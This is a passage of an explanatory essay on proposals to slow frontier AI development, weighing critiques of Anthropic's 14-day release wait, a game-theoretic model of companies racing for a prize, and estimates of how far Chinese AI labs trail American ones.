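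Many critics thought this was far too little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compared it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. The US congressman Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligent AI permanently. In reply to such demands, Amodei said a pause was "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build the technology first and AI would bring great benefits.

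Simple arithmetic supports the critics of the 14-day wait more than those of the proposed law. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would reach a decisive level of capability. In that case, 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two Amodei had asked for. At the productivity Gan assumes, 12 weeks of safety research would remove about a fifth of later hazard, and a year would remove nearly two-thirds. The actual delays would be shorter if companies used the waiting periods to prepare their next experiments.

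Voluntary restraint also has a weakness that waiting longer can't fix. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models three companies racing for a commercial prize. Each keeps most of the benefit of going faster but bears only part of the added danger, so they develop AI at full speed, which takes 18 months. Under a common rule that serves their joint interests best, they take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 4 percent. If only one company follows the rule, its rivals slow down only partway.

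These figures depend on the same assumed productivity of safety research, but the incentive to race also depends on other factors. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for audits but doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. Mowshowitz makes a related objection to Anthropic's strategy in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The company hopes its example will lead others to adopt better safety practices, but by building the strongest models it also encourages them to race towards superintelligence.

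The most politically influential objection to slowing AI development is that China would overtake the United States. An agreement also looks difficult, since China has called the proposals for pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American progress slowed, Chinese companies would also slow down because they would have less to copy.

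On this estimate, limits on computing power or on automated AI research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Waiting longer to release finished models might not shrink the lead at all, because Chinese companies would also have to wait to learn from them. But American companies could keep developing stronger models in private during the delay, so it would do little to slow the growth of AI capabilities.
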